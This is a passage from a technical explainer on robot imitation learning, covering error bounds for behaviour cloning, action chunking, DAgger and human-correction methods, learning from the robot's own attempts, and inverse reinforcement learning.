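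As a further check, Pan and colleagues recorded new tool-hanging demonstrations from a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation. These demonstrations contained no conflicting actions to average, yet flow still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the plain policy. Pan and colleagues credit the advantage to computing the action in several steps, each with its own training target, combined with some noise during training. A two-step policy with these features but no random sampling roughly matched flow. These benchmarks apparently contain few situations where the demonstrations conflict, but a robot could still face one if it learns from a family whose members pass the vase on different sides.

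### How small mistakes add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much worse a cloned policy can perform because its mistakes change what it observes next. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations from the teacher's demonstrations. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the expected extra penalty would be εT.

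But a mistake may carry the robot somewhere the teacher never was, and ε says nothing about how the policy behaves there. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Until the first mistake the robot is still on the teacher's path, so ε does apply up to that point, and the bound follows in three lines:

- The probability of at least one mistake in T steps is at most εT.
- The extra cost when there is a mistake is at most T.
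- The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT · T = εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if one mistake doesn't lead to others, and the worst-case bound on the extra cost is 10. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected number of mistakes to 0.2 but quadruples the bound to 40. The bound is slightly loose because it also counts steps before the mistake. Counting only the steps from the first mistake onwards gives εT(T + 1)/2, or 5.05 for T = 100, which still grows with the square of T.

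Ross and Bagnell found an example with only three states in which the total error grows this fast, so no proof can remove the square without further assumptions. The example depends on mistakes that the robot can't undo, such as dropping and breaking a glass, rather than ones it may well recover from, such as letting its gripper drift a centimetre on the way to the rack. The result led to methods such as DAgger, in which the teacher labels the situations that the robot itself gets into.

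### Reconciling the later proofs

For over a decade, the square of T was the standard explanation for the failures of behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then proved a bound in which T doesn't appear. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy trained with the log-loss satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is the expected total reward, π* the teacher's policy and π̂ the learned one. R is the largest total reward the task can give, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the program chooses among. For a task that either succeeds or fails, R is 1. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 140/n, so 14,000 demonstrations would bring the robot within one percentage point of the teacher's success rate, whether the task takes a hundred steps or ten thousand. With a hundred demonstrations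 the bound is 1.4, which is uninformative because two success rates can't differ by more than 1, so the formula is useful mainly for showing how the number of demonstrations needed scales.

The proof is based on whole demonstrations rather than single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the teacher at least once during the task. Robot and teacher follow the same path until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whether it is measured on the robot's runs or the teacher's, and the lost reward is at most Rρ. Training with the log-loss keeps ρ to roughly log|Π|/n, however long the task is. A longer task gives the robot more chances to make a mistake, but each demonstration also contains more evidence for ruling out bad candidate policies.

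The two results are consistent because they hold different quantities fixed. If ρ is 0.1 over 100 steps, ε is about 0.001, as in the example above. Ross and Bagnell keep ε fixed when the task doubles in length, so ρ rises to 0.2 and the bound to 0.2 · 200 = 40. Foster and colleagues keep the number of demonstrations fixed, so ρ stays at 0.1 and the bound rises only to 20. If the robot gets a single point for success, their bound stays at 0.1 for any length.

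For this guarantee, Foster and colleagues assume that the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, that the teacher's policy is among the candidates, and that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as most neural networks do. People don't always act the same way in the same situation, and the guarantee is weaker for such teachers. If every step is scored, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T. In the team's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where both teachers were trained programs rather than people, the loss relative to the teacher did not grow with the length of the task.

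Robot movements raise a further problem because they are continuous. If a policy moves the gripper 2.001 centimetres where the teacher moved it 2.000, the difference counts as an error. By that standard practically every policy goes wrong on the first step, so ρ is 1 and the bounds above are uninformative. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a program can learn simple continuous functions to within an error of 1/n and still never match one exactly. The useful measures are how far the policy's action is from the teacher's and whether the gap then widens.

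The gap between a robot's error on the demonstrations and its error during execution can widen very quickly. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the error during execution is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrations, where T is the number of steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The problems look harmless because disturbances die out both when the robot is left alone and when the teacher is in control.

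A simplified case shows how this can happen. Let x be the robot's sideways deviation from its path, u the correction, and x′ the deviation one step later.

| | How the deviation changes | The teacher's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | x′ = 0.9x + u | u = −0.9x | x′ = 0 |
| Robot B | x′ = −0.9x + u | u = 0.9x | x′ = 0 |
| Robot A with B's rule | x′ = 0.9x + u | u = 0.9x | x′ = 1.8x |

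Without correction, either robot's deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step, while each teacher removes all of it in one step. But if robot A uses the rule that suits robot B, a deviation of 1 millimetre grows to 36 centimetres after ten steps. If the teacher never leaves the path, the deviation is always zero, so the robot can't learn from the demonstrations which rule is right. In this simple case the policy could ignore sideways deviations, but Simchowitz and colleagues design their problems so that a policy that did nothing would fail to match the demonstrations.

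Their result covers every method that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without further trials. It doesn't show that ordinary tasks are like this, and the simulated walking robot, whose movements are also continuous, is evidence that many aren't. Plain cloning is safe if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path, and the proof doesn't apply to policies that aren't smooth, that have memory, or whose randomness depends on the situation. On one of the constructed problems, a diffusion policy drifted less than a plain squared-distance policy, and it did better still when it executed four or eight actions at a time.

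### Action chunks

An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that a policy predicts from one observation. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the policy predicts again. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trace the present form of action chunking to the 2023 papers that introduced ACT and Diffusion Policy, and report that nearly every large robot policy since then has used it. In their simulated version of the tool-hanging task, chunking raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

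A robot in the middle of a chunk is acting on old information, but Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that ignoring new information can stop errors from growing. Robot A with robot B's rule again provides an example. The rule's plan for a deviation x is one correction of 0.9x and then nothing, because a single correction would be enough on robot B. On robot A, that correction increases the deviation to 1.8x. But if the robot then follows the rest of the plan without correcting again, the deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step. By the end of a chunk of seven actions, it is 1.8 · 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.96 times what it was at the start. After ten steps in a single chunk, a deviation of 1 millimetre becomes 0.7 millimetres, whereas correcting at every step increases it to 36 centimetres.

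In the general proof, a system is stable if two copies of it that receive the same commands converge, with the gap between them after t steps at most Cρᵗ times the original gap. Here ρ is a decay rate below 1, not the probability in the proof by Foster and colleagues, and C allows for some growth at the start. If the system is stable and the chunks are long enough, the error over the whole task stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with C and with how sharply the policy reacts to changes. The robot must execute the chunk, because predicting ten actions and using only the first does not give this protection.

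Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it depends on the system being stable. They argue that a robot arm is usually stable if the policy sends positions for the hand and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. A robot balancing on two legs is unstable and would fall over if it stopped reacting. For unstable systems, they propose changing the data instead. While the teacher demonstrates, the software adds small random errors to the movements but records the action the teacher intended, so the recordings show how to return to the path. Some demonstrations must be left undisturbed, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones would learn a slightly shifted path.

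### Testing the stability assumption

In October 2026, Goyal, in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, checked whether robot tasks have the stability that the proof requires. The test covered twelve simulated tasks, among them tool hanging, opening drawers and turning on a tap. Starting from thousands of points within each task, Goyal added a small error to one action, about as large as a trained policy's usual error, and replayed the following actions unchanged. The distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs then gave a rate of growth λ:

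log(distance after j steps) ≈ constant + λj

A point counted as stable if, at that rate, the distance would at least halve over 24 steps, and as unstable if it would at least double. The repeated trials also had to agree well enough to show whether the distance was shrinking or growing. All other points were classed as unresolved.

Stable points made up between 0 and 5.5% of the total, depending on the task and on whether the actions came from a demonstration or a policy. Unstable points made up 3% to 31%, and the rest, always more than two thirds, were unresolved. Most of the unresolved points had a rate too close to zero to pass the threshold, so more repetitions would not have changed these percentages much.

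The share of unstable points depends heavily on how long the runs are followed. Over the first 8 steps it was 40% to 85%, because the runs typically separated quickly and then stayed about the same distance apart. Early growth alone doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, since the constant C in their definition allows for it, but their proof needs the gap to close afterwards, and it mostly didn't. The form of the commands may explain this. If the policy commands relative movements, such as "2 centimetres to the left", a hand that starts a centimetre off stays a centimetre off, whereas a command to move to an absolute position would bring it back.

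The proof still holds, but the effect it describes probably can't be the main reason chunks work on these tasks. In tool hanging, where Lazzati and colleagues found one of the biggest gains, Goyal classified only 1.4% of the points in the demonstrations as stable and 31% as unstable. Runaway growth also seems less typical than the worst-case theory might suggest, since in most places a small error neither vanished nor exploded within 24 steps. Even so, a lasting error of a centimetre can make a gripper miss a handle.

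Lazzati and colleagues offer a different explanation. They tested policies that, like unchunked ones, choose a new action at every step, but base it on an observation several steps old. If chunks help because the robot commits to a plan, these delayed policies should do badly. The table gives success rates in simulation, with the best chunk length or delay for each benchmark. Libero and Robomimic are collections of simulated tasks with human demonstrations.

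| Benchmark | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic, square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic, transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic, tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay gives most or all of the benefit on Libero and a good part of it on Robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons. An older observation predates the robot's latest mistakes, so it is more like the situations in the demonstrations. People also don't respond only to what they see at that moment. When teachers opened a drawer in Libero, they gripped the handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. A policy with only the current image can't tell the start of the pause from the end, so it mixes waiting and pulling.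 An image from before the pause shows how long ago the hand arrived.

Random delays account for nearly all of the remaining gap. A policy that predicts ten actions ahead has in effect learned ten ways to choose the current action, one from the latest observation, one from the observation before it, and so on. Picking among them at random works better than relying on one, much as a group of forecasters tends to do better than a single forecaster. On a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 trials of each method per task, random delays matched or beat chunks. Training several separate networks and combining them raised the success rate further, from 12.6% to 41.5% on the transport task.

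These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks, possibly because a person's intention then spans several recorded actions that the robot has to execute together. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) offers another possible explanation for the advantage of chunks. According to Goyal's summary, chunks make up for the history that a policy lacks, and the advantage shrinks when the policy receives more past observations. The explanations overlap, and their relative importance may well differ from task to task.

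Long chunks also have a drawback, since a robot halfway through one won't react if somebody moves the mug. Most systems use chunks of a fixed length, but newer ones adjust the length as they go. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), the robot's program generates several candidate chunks, predicts what each would lead to, and keeps executing only as far as the predictions agree.

Shorter chunks are useful only if the policy reacts well to what it then observes. In Goyal's second test, the policy chose a new action after every step, so it could correct the added error. The error still hardly ever shrank reliably, even at points where it would have grown without correction. Goyal suggests that the training data caused this, because the policies trained for individual tasks had learned from demonstrations without added disturbances or deliberate examples of recovery.

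## Correcting the robot while it acts

If policies can't correct their errors because the demonstrations contain too few recoveries, one remedy is to let the robot make mistakes and have the teacher show how to recover from them. Nobody then has to predict which mistakes the robot will make.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm for this and named it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

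1. The teacher performs the task a few times, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The robot runs that policy while the computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The teacher labels each of those situations with the action a competent performer would take there.
4. The program adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
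5. The robot runs the new policy, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the end, the engineer keeps whichever policy did best in a separate test.

Suppose the robot closes its gripper two centimetres to the left of a mug handle. A competent teacher never does this, so the original demonstrations don't show how to recover. With DAgger, the teacher labels the situation "open the gripper and move right", and the next policy trains on that label.

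Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and a badly steered kart falls off. A cloned policy got no better with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck against one. The DAgger players got stuck too in the early rounds, but the teacher then labelled those situations and later policies learned to get free.

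### Why the bound now grows in proportion to T

The εT² bound for behaviour cloning comes from measuring the error rate ε only in situations the teacher visited. DAgger makes it possible to measure ε in the situations the robot itself reaches. Let u be the largest extra penalty that a single wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Then

extra penalty over the whole task ≤ u · T · ε

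The uTε bound comes from comparing runs in which the robot acts for the first t steps and the teacher finishes the job. A run where the robot hands over after t steps differs from one where it hands over a step earlier only in who chooses the action at step t. If robot and teacher would choose the same action, the result is the same, and otherwise it differs by at most u. The robot disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of its steps, so delaying the handover by one step makes the result worse by at most uε on average. Going from a run that is all teacher to one that is all robot takes T such delays, so the total difference is at most uTε.

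With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and a teacher who can correct any mistake at a cost of u = 3, the bound is 0.3. Doubling the length of the task raises it to 0.6, while the cloning bound rises from 10 to 40. But if the robot drops a glass, even an excellent teacher can't undo it. Then u can be as large as the number of steps remaining, and the bound grows with the square of T, as it does for cloning.

DAgger itself is guaranteed to produce at least one policy that meets this bound, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the situations from all the rounds. Retraining on everything collected so far keeps the average loss over many rounds close to that best policy's loss. Each round's loss comes from the situations that round's policy reached, so at least one policy must do about as well in its own situations. If no policy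 available to the program can fit all the data, ε stays high and the guarantee is weak.

DAgger needs a teacher who is available in every round and knows the right action in situations a good performer would never get into. The planning program could label thousands of these situations automatically, but a person has to watch the robot make mistakes while continually moving a joystick that has no effect on it.

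### When interaction is worth the trouble

Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning doesn't contain T, so when its assumptions hold, a long task is not in itself a reason to use DAgger. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found a different benefit, which depends on what the learner's network can represent. The teacher's value function scores each action in each situation by the total reward to expect if the robot takes that action and the teacher acts from then on. The table shows when a learner can match the teacher's total reward with a manageable amount of data in the worst case.

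| What the network can represent | From recorded demonstrations | With the teacher labelling the robot's situations |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's policy | Yes | Yes |
| The teacher's value function | No | Yes |
| Only the reward function | No | No |

A value function can be much simpler than a policy. If a teacher empties a tray of twelve identical glasses in whatever order she likes, a policy that imitates her has to predict which glass comes next, but the value function gives all twelve the same score. A robot that relies on the scores may well start with a different glass and reach situations that she never recorded, where it needs her labels.

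Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, looks for the candidate value function under which the teacher's labelled actions outscore the robot's by the widest margin. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high scores, and repeats both steps. They tested it on four simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with a small neural network as the teacher. When the learner's network was as large as the teacher's, cloning and DAgger both did well. With smaller learner networks, both did worse, while OVI held up much better. The results on these toy problems show that the effect exists, but not how large it would be for a robot arm.

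The theory also assumes a finite list of possible actions. Continuous movements provide another reason to interact. In the earlier example of robots A and B, once robot A has drifted by a millimetre, a single label from the teacher shows which steering rule is right.

### Letting a person decide when to take over

In plain DAgger, the human teacher's actions are recorded as labels but don't control the robot. An optional version executes the teacher's action with probability β at each step and the robot's otherwise, lowering β from round to round. According to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), drivers experience this switching as a delay in the controls. People who feel that they have lost some control tend to overcorrect, which makes the labels worse and can make the vehicle unstable. Letting a half-trained policy drive a car is also dangerous.

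Their alternative, human-gated DAgger, leaves the switching to the person. The robot acts until the person sees it heading for trouble, takes over completely, brings it back to safety and returns control. The computer adds only these interventions to the training data:

new data = {(oₜ, aₜ) : gₜ = 1}

Here oₜ is the robot's observation, aₜ is the person's action, and gₜ is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. During an intervention, the person drives normally and feels the car respond, so the recorded actions should be about as good as those in an ordinary demonstration.

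Kelly and colleagues tested policies in a real car weaving between simulated parked cars. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once in about a kilometre of driving. The DAgger policy left the road once and collided once over a similar distance, and the human-gated policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues note that this is too little driving to establish a difference. The policies ranked the same in their simulations, where DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the person had less control.

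Interventions also show where a policy is unreliable. The team trained several networks at once and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty measured when people took over in the later rounds. In simulation, policies that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it.

Human gating loses some of DAgger's theoretical appeal. The proof requires labels from all the situations the robot reaches, but the person labels only those that look bad enough to interrupt. A robot that is slow or clumsy without being dangerous may never get a correction. The person also has to notice trouble in time to act, which rules out very fast tasks.

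The method is nevertheless practical enough for current household robots. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to train one policy that folds several kinds of clothing with two arms. An operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake, such as misaligning the cloth or grasping it incompletely. Su and colleagues suggest using the intervention rate to judge whether more corrections are worth collecting. That seems sensible as long as the operator's standards stay the same, since the rate also falls when a tired operator lets more mistakes pass.

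### Learning from the robot's own attempts

All these versions of DAgger treat the teacher's action as the right answer, so the best they aim for is a robot as good as its teacher. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, add that corrections are unlikely to fix everything even short of that. Taking over disrupts the task, operators vary in quality, and they can't do much about subtle matters such as overall speed. The team, at Physical Intelligence, therefore combined demonstrations and corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error against a reward. Their method, RECAP, has four steps:

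1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an operator ready to take over, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded.
2. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large penalty. This prediction, with a minus sign, is the value V.
3. The program computes an advantage for each recorded action, which measures whether things went better than predicted afterwards.
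4. The program retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. When the robot later does the task for real, that input says "positive".

Every step costs one point, so the advantage of an action over the next 50 steps, or one second, is

A = −50 + V(after 50 steps) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts that a robot making espresso has 200 steps to go. If it predicts 130 steps one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot fumbles the filter holder and the network instead predicts 180 steps, the advantage is −30. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's attempts counted as positive. Human corrections counted as positive whatever their computed advantage.

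The extra input is what allows the robot to improve on its examples. Suppose a fifth of the recorded grasps are quick and the rest are slow, and 80% of the quick ones count as positive but only 30% of the slow ones. A cloned policy would grasp quickly 20% of the time. Among the positive examples, the share of quick grasps is

0.2 · 0.8 / (0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.3) = 0.4

So a policy that has learned the data well and receives the input "positive" grasps quickly 40% of the time. The robot then makes new attempts with this policy, and the next round of training can increase that share. The robot may eventually do consistently what its teachers did only on their best tries, or what it found by chance. The method has no systematic way to find other solutions. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find new ones.

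They tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task, it more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for a varied load of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. For T-shirts and shorts, the team used no human corrections, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Successes per hour for that task fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

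This is strong evidence that practice works better than imitation alone. It doesn't show that the robots surpassed their teachers, because the experiments compared them with other trained policies, not with the people who had operated them. The method makes it possible for a robot to surpass its teacher, and speed seems a likely area for this because people are often slow when operating a robot by remote control.

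### When the corrections are bad

RECAP counts every correction as positive, which is reasonable only if operators correct well, and on humanoid robots they often don't. In *ROVE* (2026), a project of the robot maker XPENG and three universities, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls a humanoid's whole body and both hands. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the robot pauses, and the operator matches its pose as closely as possible before taking over. Even skilled operators began their corrections by hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position. A policy trained to copy all the corrections also hesitated, and it did worse on both test tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone.

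*ROVE* therefore scores human actions instead of assuming they are good. It uses a value function, much as RECAP does for the robot's own actions, and places a failure penalty at the point where the operator has finished adjusting and starts to make progress. The value function is deliberately optimistic. An ordinary one predicts the average outcome, which is misleadingly low if many recordings from the same situation show a poor recovery. *ROVE* multiplies the squared error by τ when the outcome was better than predicted and by 1 − τ when it was worse. Suppose half the recordings from some situation lead to a score of −100 and half to −500. The ordinary prediction is −300. With τ = 0.9 it becomes 0.9 · (−100) + 0.1 · (−500) = −140, closer to what a good recovery can achieve, so hesitant actions score poorly by comparison.

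Over three rounds, success at wiping marks off a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80% of 20 trials, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7% of 30 trials. How much the treatment of hesitation contributed is less certain. When the team computed advantages over 50 steps instead of the default 16, moving the penalty to the start of the intervention reduced success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials.

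Corrections can also be good in one respect and poor in another. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that when people corrected a robot arm plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections was about three times as large for some joints as for others. In their method, a pretrained model proposes each movement and a small network learns to adjust it by reinforcement learning. Another network predicts how a person would correct the proposal, and how much such corrections vary for each joint. Training then limits the quantity

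ρ = average over all joints of (a − â)² / σ²

where a is the robot's action, â the predicted human correction and σ its predicted spread. If people's corrections vary by 1 degree for one joint and 3 degrees for another, a departure of 3 degrees counts as 9 for the first joint and 1 for the second. The robot has to follow the person closely where corrections agree, and is freer to find something better where they don't.

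The table gives success rates from 60 trials per task. RLT also learns adjustments to a pretrained model's movements, but it treats all corrections alike, and DSRL can't use corrections.

| Method | Phone charging | Hanging up snacks | Aligning cloth | Placing a bowl (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | 90.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
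| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

Zhao and colleagues also ran DAgger on phone charging, where it reduced success from 90% to 63.3%. Together with the *ROVE* result, this suggests that copying corrections can be worse than having none. The averages in the table depend on a small number of practice attempts, 90 per real task. With about three times as much practice, RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging. The scores for phone charging and cloth cover only the final, precise part of each task.

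Consistency is a sensible guide when corrections differ because of clumsiness or a poor interface. It doesn't protect against a shared habit, such as leaving the fruit bowl at the near end of the table. The corrections then vary little, so BEE holds the robot tightly to the wrong place.

### Who decides what counts as success

In DAgger, the teacher defines success by choosing the actions. Once a robot learns from its own attempts, someone has to score them, not necessarily the teacher. For RECAP, human raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, and the team combined these into a single label of success or failure. The engineers set the time limits, such as 200 seconds for an espresso, and chose to subtract a point for every step, so the robot learned to hurry. In three of the four BEE tasks, an operator pressed a button when the task was complete. In the fourth, which used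 a cloth, a vision program checked whether the cloth overlapped the target area by more than 85%.

Changing what counts as success can change how a robot behaves, even if nobody gives another demonstration. Amin and colleagues' robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers began to count this as a failure, and after two rounds of 600 attempts without any corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time under the stricter rule.

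Rating results therefore brings back the reward function, which demonstrations were meant to make unnecessary, but in a much simpler form. A rater only has to recognise a good result and, like the man with the bowls, doesn't need to know how to produce one.

But the shared-objective assumption now has to hold for the rater as well as the teacher. If the teenager were the rater, practice would only make the robot better at hiding toys. Even an honest rater can reward the wrong behaviour if the damage shows only later. A robot that puts the red-handled knife in the dishwasher gets full marks because the kitchen is tidy and the rust doesn't appear until weeks later.

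## Inferring the teacher's goal from the demonstrations

A robot can learn its reward function from people's ratings of its attempts. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead tries to infer that function from demonstrations. Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022). The inputs are the agent's behaviour in varying circumstances, the information it receives and a model of its surroundings.

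### Why a reward of zero explains everything

The first algorithms came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by working out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. If R lists the reward of every state, then for every action a that the teacher could have taken instead,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π is the table of transition probabilities when the teacher acts, P_a is the same table when the agent always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the teacher's policy. The condition therefore requires the teacher's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those a leads to. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition from the fact that the current state's reward is the same whatever the teacher does next,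 so only the value of the next state can make one action better than another.

If R is zero everywhere, or the same in every state, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. Someone who doesn't care what happens has no reason to change how they act. Such a reward function fits the demonstrations perfectly but gives the robot no basis for choosing one action over another.

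Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards under which the teacher's actions score much higher than the alternatives. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere but leaves many candidates, and most later methods differ in how they choose among them.

### Three ways to choose

Feature matching avoids the choice. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of mugs in the rack and the number of breakages:

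R(s) = w · φ(s), so a policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π)

Here φ(s) lists the features of a state, w lists their weights, and μ(π) lists the total of each feature that policy π can expect to collect, with later steps counting for less. If the robot's totals are close to the teacher's, its reward must be close too, whatever the weights are, as long as w has length 1 or less. For example, if the teacher averages 5 mugs in the rack and 0.1 breakages, and the robot averages 4.9 and 0.1, their rewards differ by at most 0.1. The algorithm repeatedly searches for weights under which the teacher outperforms every policy the robot has tried, then trains a new policy for those weights. It stops when the teacher's lead is small. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never recover the teacher's actual reward function.

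As with cloning, the guarantee is only relative to the teacher, and a teacher who knows the method can manipulate the robot through the totals. Different behaviors can also produce the same totals. A robot that puts away ten mugs one day and none the next has the same average as a teacher who puts away five every day.

Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, settles this by choosing the most evenly spread set of behaviours that still matches the totals. The formula, as Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Masked IRL*, gives each trajectory τ, meaning a whole run through the task, the probability

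p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

R(τ) is the total reward along the run, and the sum covers every run the teacher could have made (for continuous movements it becomes an integral). If three routes to the dishwasher score 2, 1 and 0, the formula predicts that the teacher will take them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The program adjusts the reward until the recorded runs are as probable as possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the program raises a feature's weight when the recorded runs contain more of that feature than the formula predicts and lowers it when they contain less. Nobody can list every run of a robot arm, so programs estimate the sum from samples.

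Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published by Ho and Ermon in 2016, sets up a contest. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem behind it as

min over r, max over π: [score of π under r − score of the teacher under r] + βH(π)

where H(π) measures how random the policy is and β sets how much that counts. The policy tries to score well, while a scoring network looks for a reward r that puts the teacher ahead. If the robot fills the rack but slams the dishwasher door, the network can widen the teacher's lead by taking points off for slamming, and the policy then has to learn to close the door gently. This works without hand-written features, but the robot needs a great deal of practice or a simulator. It is also better at producing a policy than at finding a goal, because once the robot acts just like the teacher,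 no reward puts either of them ahead.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error of such methods falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees gave a rate of only 1/√n. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations, rather than the hundred times as many that earlier guarantees implied. If no such reward fits the teacher, the robot approaches the best available fit at the same 1/n rate.

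The error in this result is the difference between the robot's runs and the teacher's. A companion result covers errors in the weights, but counts them only as far as they affect behaviour in the setting of the demonstrations. More demonstrations in that setting therefore don't help the robot choose between two goals that lead to the same behaviour there.

The same work shows how close IRL is to behaviour cloning. Given a policy trained with the log-loss, the reward for each action can be defined as β times the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. If IRL is restricted to rewards of this form, it arrives at the same policy as cloning. A cloned robot can therefore be said to pursue a goal, but the goal is only to act as the teacher did. To be more useful than cloning in a new kitchen, IRL must find simpler rewards that still make sense there.

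### The same path in a rearranged room

Suppose a kitchen is a row of five places. The robot stands at place 3 with a mug, and the dishwasher is at place 5, under the window. Each step subtracts a point. The teacher takes two steps to the right and leaves the mug in the dishwasher. One possible reward gives 10 points for a mug in the dishwasher, and another gives 10 for a mug under the window. The table shows the undiscounted totals before and after the family moves the dishwasher to place 1.

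| What the robot does | Mug in the dishwasher | Mug under the window |
|---|---|---|
| Original room: two steps right | 8 | 8 |
| Original room: two steps left | −2 | −2 |
| Original room: stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Rearranged room: two steps right | −2 | 8 |
| Rearranged room: two steps left | 8 | −2 |
| Rearranged room: stay put | 0 | 0 |

In the original room the two columns are identical, so a thousand demonstrations there would be no more informative than one. In the rearranged room, a robot with the window reward walks to the bare wall and puts the mug on the floor. A single demonstration in that room would have shown which reward matches the teacher's goal, which is another reason to collect demonstrations in varied surroundings.

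The odds that an action succeeds can change after the demonstrations, just as the position of the furniture can. Suppose a wet mug slips out of the gripper and breaks half the time. The owner's reward is 4 points for a mug in the rack and −2 for a broken one, so carrying a mug is worth 1 point on average and leaving it is worth 0. Carrying is also worth 1 point under the reversed reward, −2 for the rack and 4 for a breakage, so the two rewards can't be distinguished from demonstrations with this gripper. If a rubber grip then cuts breakages to 10%, carrying is worth 3.4 points under the owner's reward and −1.4 under the reversed one, and a robot with the reversed reward would stop clearing the table.

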